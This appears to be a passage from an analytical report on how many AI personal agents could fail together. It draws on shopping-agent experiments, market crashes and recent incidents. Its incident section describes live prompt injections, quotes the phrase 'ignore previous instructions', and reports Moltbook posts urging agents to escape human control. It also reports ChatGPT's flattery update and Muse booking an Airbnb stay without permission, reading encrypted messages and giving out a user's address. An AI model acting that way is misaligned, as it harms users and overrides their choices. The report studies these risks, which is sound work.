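Other market experiments also find that the choice of model matters. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested many models in a simple market with six traders and 50 periods, and found a wide range of behaviour. It suggests that earlier experiments may have made AI traders look stabilising because they included too few kinds of agent. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. This helps when the expectations are right. After a false report, though, some people might hesitate or forget to trade, which accidentally limits the damage, and agents would be less likely to do so.

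### Whether shopping agents buy the same product

Shopping is closer to what personal agents do, but it usually has no single right answer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) offered agents eight products at a time in a mock online shop, from toothpaste to washing machines. They told the agents to choose something suitable for a typical person and gave no other preferences. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

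The agents' purchases varied. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini each chose it about 25% of the time. But purchases were concentrated in some categories, and no agent chose certain brands of stapler. The researchers shuffled the products between trials, which probably spread the purchases out. If every agent had seen the same layout, more of them might have bought the same product.

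Layout had a large effect on which products the agents chose, and the effect differed between models. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the two on the right. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made it about five times as likely to be chosen. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the effect.

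An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop made all three models more likely to choose a product. If an agent would normally choose a product 10% of the time, the badge would raise that to 24% for Claude, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini. If a shop attached the badge to a faulty product by mistake, agents using all three models would buy more of it. A more varied set of models would change the size of the error but wouldn't prevent it.

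By contrast, the wording of a product description can affect one model much more than another. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite the description of a mousepad using sales data from GPT-4.1 buyers. The mousepad's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points among GPT-4.1 agents and 5.3 points among Claude agents, with no clear change among Gemini agents. Across all products, such rewriting made no significant difference in three-quarters of the tests.

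Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash during the research, so Allouah and colleagues could measure the effect of a model update. The products and their prices stayed the same, but the most popular brand of office lamp changed, as did the most popular brand of toilet paper. One Fitbit watch's share fell by 25.1 percentage points, and a washing machine's fell by 25.6. The preview version had slightly favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while its replacement favoured those in the top row.

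If a million agents bought watches in the month after such an update, a loss of 25 points would mean about 250,000 fewer orders for that watch. Other makers might run out of stock. Every agent could still have made a good purchase, because several watches may suit a typical person equally well. The harm would come from a quarter of the orders moving at once for a reason the sellers couldn't see. The mock-shop result covers only one update, but it is some of the most direct evidence that a routine update can change the behaviour of many agents together.

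Real users' wishes would vary more than the instructions in this experiment. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritise price, all three models became far more sensitive to it. Imas, Lee and Misra found that agents reproduce, and may amplify, differences between the people who instruct them, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025). They also found that people vary in how well they can instruct an agent. Personal preferences should therefore make purchases less uniform than in the mock shop, except among users who leave the choice to the agent.

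### When the number of model providers matters

Kohli and Ross et al. agree that a false report does great harm when every agent believes it. But accurate shared information improved prices in the market Ross et al. built. In Hansen and Lee's simulation, prices also approached the true value quickly when traders followed signals that were mostly right.

But Kohli's risk checks are an exception to the rule that accurate information helps. The agents all read correct volatility figures, and their sales still deepened the falls. Buying an underpriced asset raises its price until there is no reason to buy more, but selling because prices are unstable can make them more unstable and give other agents a reason to sell. Similarly, after an accurate strike notice, each rebooking leaves fewer seats, which could prompt other agents to rebook.

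The studies seem to disagree more sharply about whether it matters that most agents run on one company's model. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider, and Kohli found that concentration didn't increase market-wide selling. The two results aren't fully independent, because Kohli took the baseline similarity between providers' models from Ross and colleagues. But Kohli's finding also held when the agents' views were fully independent, so it doesn't depend on that baseline alone.

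The other faults began inside one provider or one model, so the number of affected agents depended directly on how many people used it. These were Kohli's compromised provider, the reversed colours that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet fail, and the Gemini update that shifted a quarter of some products' sales. By contrast, the false comments, the shop's badge and the volatility figures came from outside the models and affected agents from every company.

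Knowing where the fault began therefore resolves most of the disagreement. The split between model and source correlation implies that concentration matters most when a fault begins inside one model. Kohli's 5.7-fold difference also assumes that the fault stays in that model, and it would be smaller if other companies' models shared the same weakness.

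## Incidents among agents in use

Incidents involve real products, users and web pages, but most reports of them give only the number of agents or people exposed to a fault, or the number of attempts to cause one. They rarely give the number harmed, which can be far smaller.

### Hostile instructions on live web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After excluding tutorials and news articles that only discussed such phrases, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

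Site operators had written 81% of these injections, and many seem to have wanted to deter or annoy AI visitors, not rob the AIs' users. The most common type was an instruction to return random numbers. Another, which appeared on 540 pages of a single site, was an instruction to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic and trust no other. Across this search and two smaller ones, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so a model that follows one template could fail on many unrelated sites.

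The injections often stay online for a long time. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. Some injections later disappeared when an owner edited the page or a job listing expired. The injections probably have low reach, because they were rarer on the most popular sites and comparatively rare on airline and banking sites.

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, but didn't look for victims. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when software had first reduced the page to plain text, as the agent's software did in the Lisbon example. Plain text removes the formatting that would show a model that the instruction was hidden from human visitors.

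Google ran a similar search and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but their methods were crude. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying count, so the increase could be dozens of cases or thousands. The security firm Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

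These searches can overstate or understate the danger. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that hidden AI-directed text on GitHub, a site for sharing code, was mainly used by owners to direct their own agents. But the searches would miss plain false notices, such as a forged strike alert.

Two live campaigns came closer to a common-mode attack. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found attackers pushing hostile pages up the search results, which increased the pages' reach. One page posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler sent its own agent to the page, and the agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models tested. The other page impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Two models classified the page as legitimate, but none did when they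 also had access to the real site. These results come from Zscaler's tests, so the number of real agents that paid is unknown.

### Attacks on a forum for agents

Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People take part through their agents, many of which run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. A popular post is a source that many agents share.

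Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counted 506 prompt injections among 22,614 posts and comments in 72 hours. A few accounts produced much of the hostile material. One account produced 86% of the manipulative content and made 61% of the attempts to inject commands into the forum's programming interface. Michael Riegler, a researcher at the Norwegian institute Simula, said that people had instructed the agents to behave this way, according to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*.

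*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of activity by 27,269 agents and came closer than a count of injections to measuring how many agents obeyed them. Of the responses to attack posts, 4.9% complied and 7.5% warned against the attack or reported it. Another 17.0% discussed the attack's ideas as philosophy, because many of the most popular attacks urged agents to free themselves from human control.

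The 4.9% is a share of responses, so it leaves out agents that read an attack and ignored it, as well as any that obeyed without posting a reply. Writing a compliant comment is also much less serious than sending money. One post contained a direct test of obedience, a hidden instruction to reply with the word "pineapple" and a username. Replies to it would have shown which agents obeyed, but not which ones read the post and did nothing.

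The attacks could reach many readers quickly, since half of all posts received their first comment within 16 seconds. But there is little sign that they passed from agent to agent in long chains. 88.8% of comments replied directly to the original post, and no conversation went more than four replies deep. This pattern fits a common-mode failure better than a cascade, although agents could also have repeated a message elsewhere.

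A fault in the forum exposed far more agents than any single post. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company's researchers found an access key in the site's public code that let them read and change the whole database. The database held login tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, which anyone could have used to post under an agent's name. An attacker could also have added an injection to popular posts. The researchers confirmed that they could edit posts by changing one.

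Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz first made contact, but the gap had been open for an unknown time before that. Wiz describes what an attacker could have done but doesn't report that anyone did it. Fewer people were at risk than the 1.5 million figure suggests, because the agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

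Pravda is a Moscow-based network of websites that publishes pro-Kremlin claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. They work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and argue that the network's real audience is AI systems. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 human visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

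NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers and debunked them in 48%, The Decoder reports. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic study carried out the following month, found a much smaller effect. It tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, and of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

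The academic researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for mixing up answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They suggested that the chatbots may have cited Pravda because their searches found nothing better, not because the network had corrupted the models. Nearly all the citations of Pravda came in response to narrow questions that reputable outlets hadn't covered, a gap known as a data void.

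Later studies also produced very different rates, which seem to depend heavily on the questions asked. The table includes the Demos think tank's results, taken from InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), and, in the last row, results from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study commissioned by a group that monitors disinformation.

| Study | What the questions covered | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
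|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | A mix of widely debunked and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from another Russian propaganda group | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested claims in data voids | 70% for Claude Sonnet 5, 71% for Mistral Large |

The largest study supports the sceptics about ordinary use. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, report that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially when the questions are about Ukraine in general. More than half of the answers that give the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. Greene and Shapiro say that earlier studies used too few models and questions.

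These findings can be consistent with GDI's. Most people never ask about a data void, so reach is low, but chatbots asked about one may be very susceptible. The two models GDI tested come from different companies and had almost the same failure rate, which suggests that using a different model wouldn't help much. The two models may have failed on different questions, but the academic researchers saw several chatbots support false claims in response to the same prompts.

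Their results also allow a rough estimate of error correlation in a product people were using. Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers. If its repeated answers had failed independently, two answers to the same prompt would have disagreed about 23% of the time. They disagreed 17% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.27. The estimate rests on only about 14 failures, but it suggests that a bad source may mislead many users of one product but not others who ask the same question.

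In the first hour after a forged travel alert appears, the airport may not have published a denial. During this temporary data void, even a careful agent that searches for other reports could find nothing to contradict the alert.

None of these studies counted users who believed a false answer or acted on it. The episode also had no clear end, because the chatbots could keep finding the network's articles. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of hostile state sites that AI companies could exclude.

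### Malicious add-ons and a compromised library

OpenClaw users can extend their agents with add-ons, called skills, from a site called ClawHub. Fortune (2026) reports that the research group OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills there, all uploaded within days. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and tried to steal data or the contents of digital wallets. One appeared on ClawHub's front page, where many more users would have seen it.

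That skill tricked users into pasting a command that downloaded the harmful code. Relying on users to do this would have limited the damage, since some people who saw the skill wouldn't have installed it and others wouldn't have pasted the command. The reported figure of 14 is the number of malicious skills, not victims, and one popular skill could do more harm than the other 13 together.

A fault in underlying software can spread to users who never chose a suspicious add-on. LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. In March 2026, attackers published tampered versions that searched the computers they ran on for passwords and access keys. The site hosting the packages removed them within hours.

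Only systems that installed a tampered version of LiteLLM in those few hours were at risk, so its tens of millions of monthly downloads overstate the exposure. Systems set to keep an older version were safe. Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so even the downloads during those hours would overstate the number of people affected. The number harmed would be smaller still, because an attacker has to use a stolen key before its owner replaces it.

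The case matters for personal agents because agents that use different models can all depend on LiteLLM. A company that uses it to divide its agents' work among three model providers could still expose every agent to one bad library update.

### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

The clearest common-mode failure so far came from OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. After the update, the model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened other signals that limited flattery.

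OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Its tests, including a trial with a small share of users, had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off.

ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users at the time, so a very large number of people were exposed, though not all users used GPT-4o during those days. No attacker or poisoned page was involved, and the fault didn't have to spread from one user to another. The harm is much harder to count, because a user whom ChatGPT encouraged to quit a job might have quit anyway. Most users probably read the praise and did nothing unusual.

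ChatGPT was mainly answering questions, but a personal agent with the same fault might approve a foolish purchase because its user seemed keen on it. The fault may also be harder to notice in an agent. Users of ChatGPT could compare strange answers online, whereas a purchase that an agent should have questioned may look normal to the person who wanted it.

### Muse's mishaps and recent outages

Most of the detailed reports about Muse come from Meta's staff. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts about Muse reading encrypted messages, inventing purchases and sending chats apparently meant for other people. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of posts at more than two dozen. One employee was chatting about the weather for fishing when Muse mentioned two bank balances unprompted. Another said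 Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

Meta said these were isolated incidents, and that many were hallucinations, or invented content, that it had since fixed. A spokesperson added that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one, according to *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026). If the faulty versions never left the company, only staff were exposed. But we don't know how many staff tested Muse or how many public users had the same fault, so two dozen posts can't be turned into a failure rate.

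A member of Meta's Superintelligence team wrote that built-in prompts urged Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to invent messages in response. If that explanation is right, every copy with those prompts might have had the same tendency. The reports could then have a common cause, even if they look isolated because each copy invented something different.

The access to Signal, an encrypted messaging app, was different because others could reproduce it. With help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, Reuters got Muse to read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone and through accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. This didn't work on an iPhone. One employee found Muse had notification access by default on Android, but Meta said users must opt in to it and the Mac tools also need explicit permission. Any user who had granted the relevant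 permission could have been exposed, but Muse didn't necessarily read or disclose their messages.

Muse has also failed individual members of the public. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a Toronto man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer the man's home address without his knowledge, and the buyer turned up late at night. This harmed the man, but one case doesn't show that many Muse agents failed together.

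Companies' efforts to keep agents out might also affect people who don't use them. Ma names Chase, Wells Fargo and United Airlines among the companies involved in a surge of outages in November 2026. Some companies have been upgrading their networks to block agents, and Ma suggests that these upgrades may be contributing to the outages. The effects of the outages can't be compared without knowing how long each lasted and how many users it affected. An outage at an airline would stop every agent from rebooking there, whichever model it used, along with customers trying to rebook on their own.

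### Whether one source has misled a very large number of agents

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of one source misleading a very large number of personal agents into acting. The nearest cases involve AI systems that repeated false information. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of online groups that deliberately post falsehoods for AI systems to collect got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. 机器之心's *AI也会「以讹传讹」？* (2026) recounts how Chinese state television showed in March 2026 that fake reviews and rankings had led AI systems to recommend a smart wristband that didn't exist. A personal agent might have tried to buy the wristband, but neither case includes a count of people or agents that acted on the falsehood.

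The lack of a documented case is weak evidence of safety, because Muse and Dots have been available only since September. If mass deceptions happened once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in three months would still be 78%. Three months without one is strong evidence only against a rate of about one a month or more, and only if somebody would have noticed each event.

Few people outside the companies that provide the agents are well placed to notice when one forged page deceives many of them. The page's owner might see a million visits without knowing which agents believed it, and an airline would see a rush of bookings without knowing what the agents had read. Only an agent's provider is likely to have records of both what it read and what it did, and if a deception reached several companies' agents, those records would be split among the companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues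 (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that agents on the open internet have no central governing authority, and that failures there can appear at the scale of a whole population.

Security companies can scan public pages without access to those logs, which helps explain why they report attempts more often than losses. They also sell protection against the attacks they count. Measuring the harm would require providers to publish how many of their agents read a known hostile page and how many then did what the attacker intended. The academic study on Pravda includes a related request that AI companies release aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

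## Market crashes and rumours as historical evidence

Nobody has documented one source misleading a very large number of personal agents, but single sources have misled large numbers of stock traders, some of whom use software that reacts to news automatically. Exchanges record the time of every trade, so researchers can measure how quickly a shared error takes effect and how much of the damage a correction reverses.

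### An old bankruptcy story that looked new

On Monday 8 September 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines lost three-quarters of their value within minutes because of a 2002 newspaper article reporting the company's bankruptcy that December. A copy was still on the website of a Florida newspaper, the *Sun-Sentinel*, and over the weekend it appeared on the site's list of most viewed business stories. Google's crawler, a program that collects pages for the search index, found it there. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008), the crawler treated the story as new because the page showed the weekend's date.

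On Monday, a reporter for an investment newsletter searched the web for recent bankruptcies, took the story for news and sent a summary to Bloomberg, whose terminals many professional traders use. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, give the timing:

| New York time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The newsletter sends its summary to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
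| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading in the shares | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg posts United's denial | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The price had regained more than half of its loss before Bloomberg posted the denial, so some traders must have doubted the story or thought the shares too cheap. The article itself contained a clue, since it gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares had opened that morning at around $12.

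Four other large US airlines also lost 26% to 32% of their market value at their lowest points, although the story contained nothing about new trouble at them. Together, the five airlines briefly lost about $3.5 billion in market value, and they were still down more than $500 million at the close.

Carvalho and colleagues estimated what United's shares would have been worth without the false story, using the wider stock market, other airlines' shares and the oil price. The shares didn't return to that estimated value until the seventh day, long after investors could have learned the truth. The researchers tested several explanations for the delay and found no evidence for any of them. Investors who sold at $3 couldn't undo their sales, because Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades.

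Personal agents could repeat almost every step of the 2008 incident. An undated notice about last year's airport strike could move up a list of popular pages, enter a search index with today's date and reach agents as news. Human review was limited in 2008 too, since one reporter's misreading reached everyone who relied on Bloomberg.

The comparison with market crashes fails for recovery. A share has a single price, so panic selling hurts even owners who never saw the story, but a few confident buyers can also reverse most of the loss for everyone by pushing the price back up. Airline tickets have no shared price to restore, so if a million agents rebook their users by mistake, somebody has to reverse a million bookings, and some of the tickets won't be refundable.

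### A false tweet from a genuine account

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The account had nearly 2 million followers, and the tweet also appeared on Bloomberg terminals. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 had lost $136.5 billion in value, according to a Reuters report in Business Insurance, *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*.

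The Dow Jones index fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554 (MPR News, *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account*, 2013). The AP denied the tweet's claim at 1:12 pm, about four minutes after it was posted, and by 1:45 pm the Dow was back at 14,691 (Jamaica Observer, *Stocks briefly drop on fake bomb tweet*, 2013). Twitter suspended the account after about 15 minutes, by which time users had shared the tweet some 4,000 times (ABC News, *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House*, 2013).

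Many people blamed software that trades on the news. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) describes how such software worked. News services scored the words in an article for good or bad sentiment, and trading programs added up the scores. A sentence about explosions and an injured president would have scored very badly.

But the timing suggests that people sold first. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that high-frequency traders, whose programs usually react within milliseconds, did nothing for the first 15 seconds. Hunsader thought the programs joined in once prices were falling, perhaps faster than usual because they had already registered the bad news. By his count, a fifth of the market's trading volume then vanished in 20 seconds. If he was right, the tweet caused a common-mode failure among human readers, and the programs' reaction to falling prices turned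 it into a cascade. But Karppi and Crawford (2016) point out in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the algorithms make it difficult to establish what caused what.

The tweet came from the AP's real account, so checking the sender wouldn't have shown that it was false. A trader needed a second source, and 15 seconds is very little time to find one. Personal agents could act just as quickly on a source that is usually just as trustworthy.

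The AP's staff and the White House spotted the falsehood almost immediately because millions of people could see it. A forged page that mainly agents read might stay up for hours before a person looks at it. Some traders also lost money despite the quick recovery. In remarks published as *Meltdown Moments* (2013), an official of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) said that high-frequency traders had probably made money in both directions, while others sold at a loss and couldn't buy back in.

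### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash needed no false news at all. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, investigated it together. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' account at length and add data on every account that traded the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500. One E-mini was worth about $50,000. In New York time, the regulators' sequence runs as follows:

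1. At 2:32 pm, on a day when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares, which carried the pressure into the stock market.
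3. The high-frequency traders soon began selling contracts to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
4. By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, after which the E-mini stabilised and began to recover.
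5. Many individual shares kept falling because few buyers remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.
6. By 3:08 pm, most prices were close to where they had started.

The Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney (2010).

The 9% rule made the fund's program sell faster at the worst moment. Suppose 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, although no new buyers have arrived. Other programs were inflating the volume that the fund's program used as a sign of a healthy market.

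Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 of the market's more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts normally made up about a third of all trading, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. They also sold about 2,000 contracts just before the pause, as prices fell further. But the relationship between price changes and their trading was the same during the crash as on the previous three days. A few firms could therefore contribute to the fall by trading as usual, without any malfunction.

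The cause is still in dispute. The regulators gave the fund's order a central role. In a passage that the SEC Historical Society quotes, they conclude that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores prices. Nanex objected that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately at the best available price, so it wasn't pushing prices down. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the fund's trades and found that half of its sell orders did execute this way. They suggest that the usual link between E-mini prices and share prices may also have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal trading patterns in the hours before the fund began selling, which would mean that the market was already fragile.

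Borch notes that interest revived in April 2015, when police arrested the British trader Navinder Sarao. US authorities accused him of trying to push prices down by placing large sell orders that he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but that doesn't settle how much his orders contributed to the crash. Investigators can disagree for years about an event even when they have a record of every trade. They would find a joint failure of personal agents much harder to explain if several companies each held part of the records.

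The fifth step most closely resembles what could happen with personal agents. Many of the worst trades came from ordinary customers' stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a chosen level. Nobody reviewed these orders again before they took effect. A personal agent could hold a similar instruction to book a flight as soon as seats start selling quickly. If a million agents have that instruction, their bookings could set off more bookings, much as trading volume set off more sales in 2010.

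The scale of such a failure, though, depends on how tightly the participants are connected. Arbitrage links the prices of hundreds of shares within a fraction of a second, whereas a rush for flights to Lisbon has little effect on restaurant bookings in Toronto. The exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, but no single body could cancel all the purchases made by personal agents, which deal with thousands of unrelated businesses.

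### Similar rules in 1987 and similar holdings in 2007

On 19 October 1987, the Dow fell by 22.6%. Before the crash, institutions were managing $60–90 billion of shares with a method called portfolio insurance, according to figures Kohli cites. Each fund followed a formula that required it to sell as prices fell, which limits a single fund's losses if other investors are willing to buy. When many funds follow similar formulas, each fund's sales lower the price and trigger sales by the others, even if the funds don't talk to or copy one another.

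Gennotte and Leland later used a model to show that such sales can do extra damage because other investors can't tell that a formula is behind them and may think somebody has bad news. In the model, the same sales have a much smaller effect if investors know about them in advance. But portfolio insurance can't fully explain the 1987 crash. Richard Roll found that all 23 national stock markets he compared fell that month, including some with little computerised trading.

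Similar holdings linked several hedge funds in August 2007. The funds used statistical methods to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against, and had made much the same choices. Khandani and Lo inferred that one large fund probably had to sell quickly. Its sales pushed prices against everyone with the same positions, and the resulting losses forced other funds to sell too. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple version of the strategy, which lost about 7% in three days and regained most of it on the fourth. The S&P 500 rose on the first two days, so anyone who watched only that index would have missed the losses.

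Personal agents may well acquire similar rules without anyone planning it, since most people leave default settings alone. If a product's default is to rebook whenever the chance of cancellation passes 50%, a single revised forecast could make every affected traveller's agent rebook at once. Kohli's simulated investment agents sold together for much the same reason.

The 2007 losses were so rapid because funds had invested with borrowed money, known as leverage. A fund that borrows $4 for every $1 of its own loses 35% of its own money when its investments fall by 7%, and its lenders may then demand repayment, which can force it to sell. A traveller whose agent makes a bad booking faces no such demand and doesn't have to make another booking. For most everyday purchases, agents would therefore affect one another mainly through shortages and rising prices rather than forced sales.

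### How sensible people can copy a mistake

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch explain how people who reason well can still all settle on a wrong answer. In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, such as a friend's opinion, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals. Suppose that each signal is right 70% of the time, independently of the others:

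1. The first person follows the signal.
2. The second person also follows the signal if it agrees with the first person's choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second person tosses a coin.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third person copies them whatever the third signal is. Even with a contrary signal, there is a 57% chance that the first two were right.
4. The third person's choice therefore reveals nothing about the third signal. The fourth person has the same evidence as the third, and copies too, as does everyone afterwards.

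If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

| First two choices | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59.5% | Everyone copies the right choice |
| Both wrong | 19.5% | Everyone copies the wrong choice |
| One of each | 21% | The process starts again |

Cascades eventually start in practically every case, and about 25% of them are wrong (19.5/(19.5 + 59.5)). If 21 people instead voted on their own signals without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time, because the vote would use all the group's information, most of which is lost when people copy.

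These cascades are also fragile. Everyone knows that the crowd's choice rests on only a few signals, so a modest amount of new public evidence can reverse it. An official denial may therefore work quickly on agents that have only copied others, if they see it.

If everyone instead read one report that was right 70% of the time, they would all be wrong 30% of the time, from the first person onward, even without copying each other. So a cascade is almost as unreliable as a single shared source.

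Personal agents don't usually see one another's decisions directly, but they see traces of them in reviews, bestseller lists and warnings that only two seats remain. We don't know whether they would give these traces too much weight. The AI traders in Hansen and Lee's game copied the majority less often than finance professionals did, but they changed their behaviour sharply when the instructions changed.

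### How false news spread on Twitter

The largest study of rumours among people is *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. They traced about 126,000 chains of tweets and retweets from 2006 to 2017, in which about 3 million people shared stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The most widely shared 1% of false chains reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000.

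Automated accounts spread true and false stories at about the same rate, so Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that people were the reason false stories spread faster. False stories were more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

A 70% difference in sharing can matter a great deal near the threshold at which a story keeps spreading. Suppose each person who shares a true story leads, on average, 0.7 others to share it, so it dies out. If people are 70% more likely to pass on a false story, each share would lead to about 1.2 more, and the story could keep spreading.

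Juul and Ugander (2021) later compared true and false chains of the same size and found that the differences in shape largely disappeared. False stories therefore seem to spread in the same way as true ones, but more readily. Fact-checkers choose stories that are already contested, so the comparison leaves out most routine news. However, Vosoughi and colleagues found similar results in a separate sample that fact-checkers hadn't chosen. Sharing can also be very concentrated. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 0.1% of the Twitter users they studied shared nearly 80% of the links to fake news sources during the 2016 US election.

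Agents don't feel disgust, so the 70% figure shouldn't be applied to them. But many will read what excited people have already shared, and an agent told to report anything important may also favour surprising news. The finding that sharing is concentrated applies more clearly to agents. If a few accounts produce most of the false stories, a few may also supply most of the bad pages that agents read, as happened with the hostile posts on Moltbook.

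### Silicon Valley Bank and agents that move deposits

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and wanted to raise new capital. The next day, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, a larger bank, took ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion before it failed.

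The run was partly a synchronised response, because the announcement was true and the bank was weak. It was also partly a cascade, because many of the customers were technology start-ups with the same investors, who urged them to leave and told one another that they were doing so. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, led a review of the failure. It concluded that social media, a closely connected group of depositors and easy electronic withdrawals might have permanently changed the speed of bank runs.

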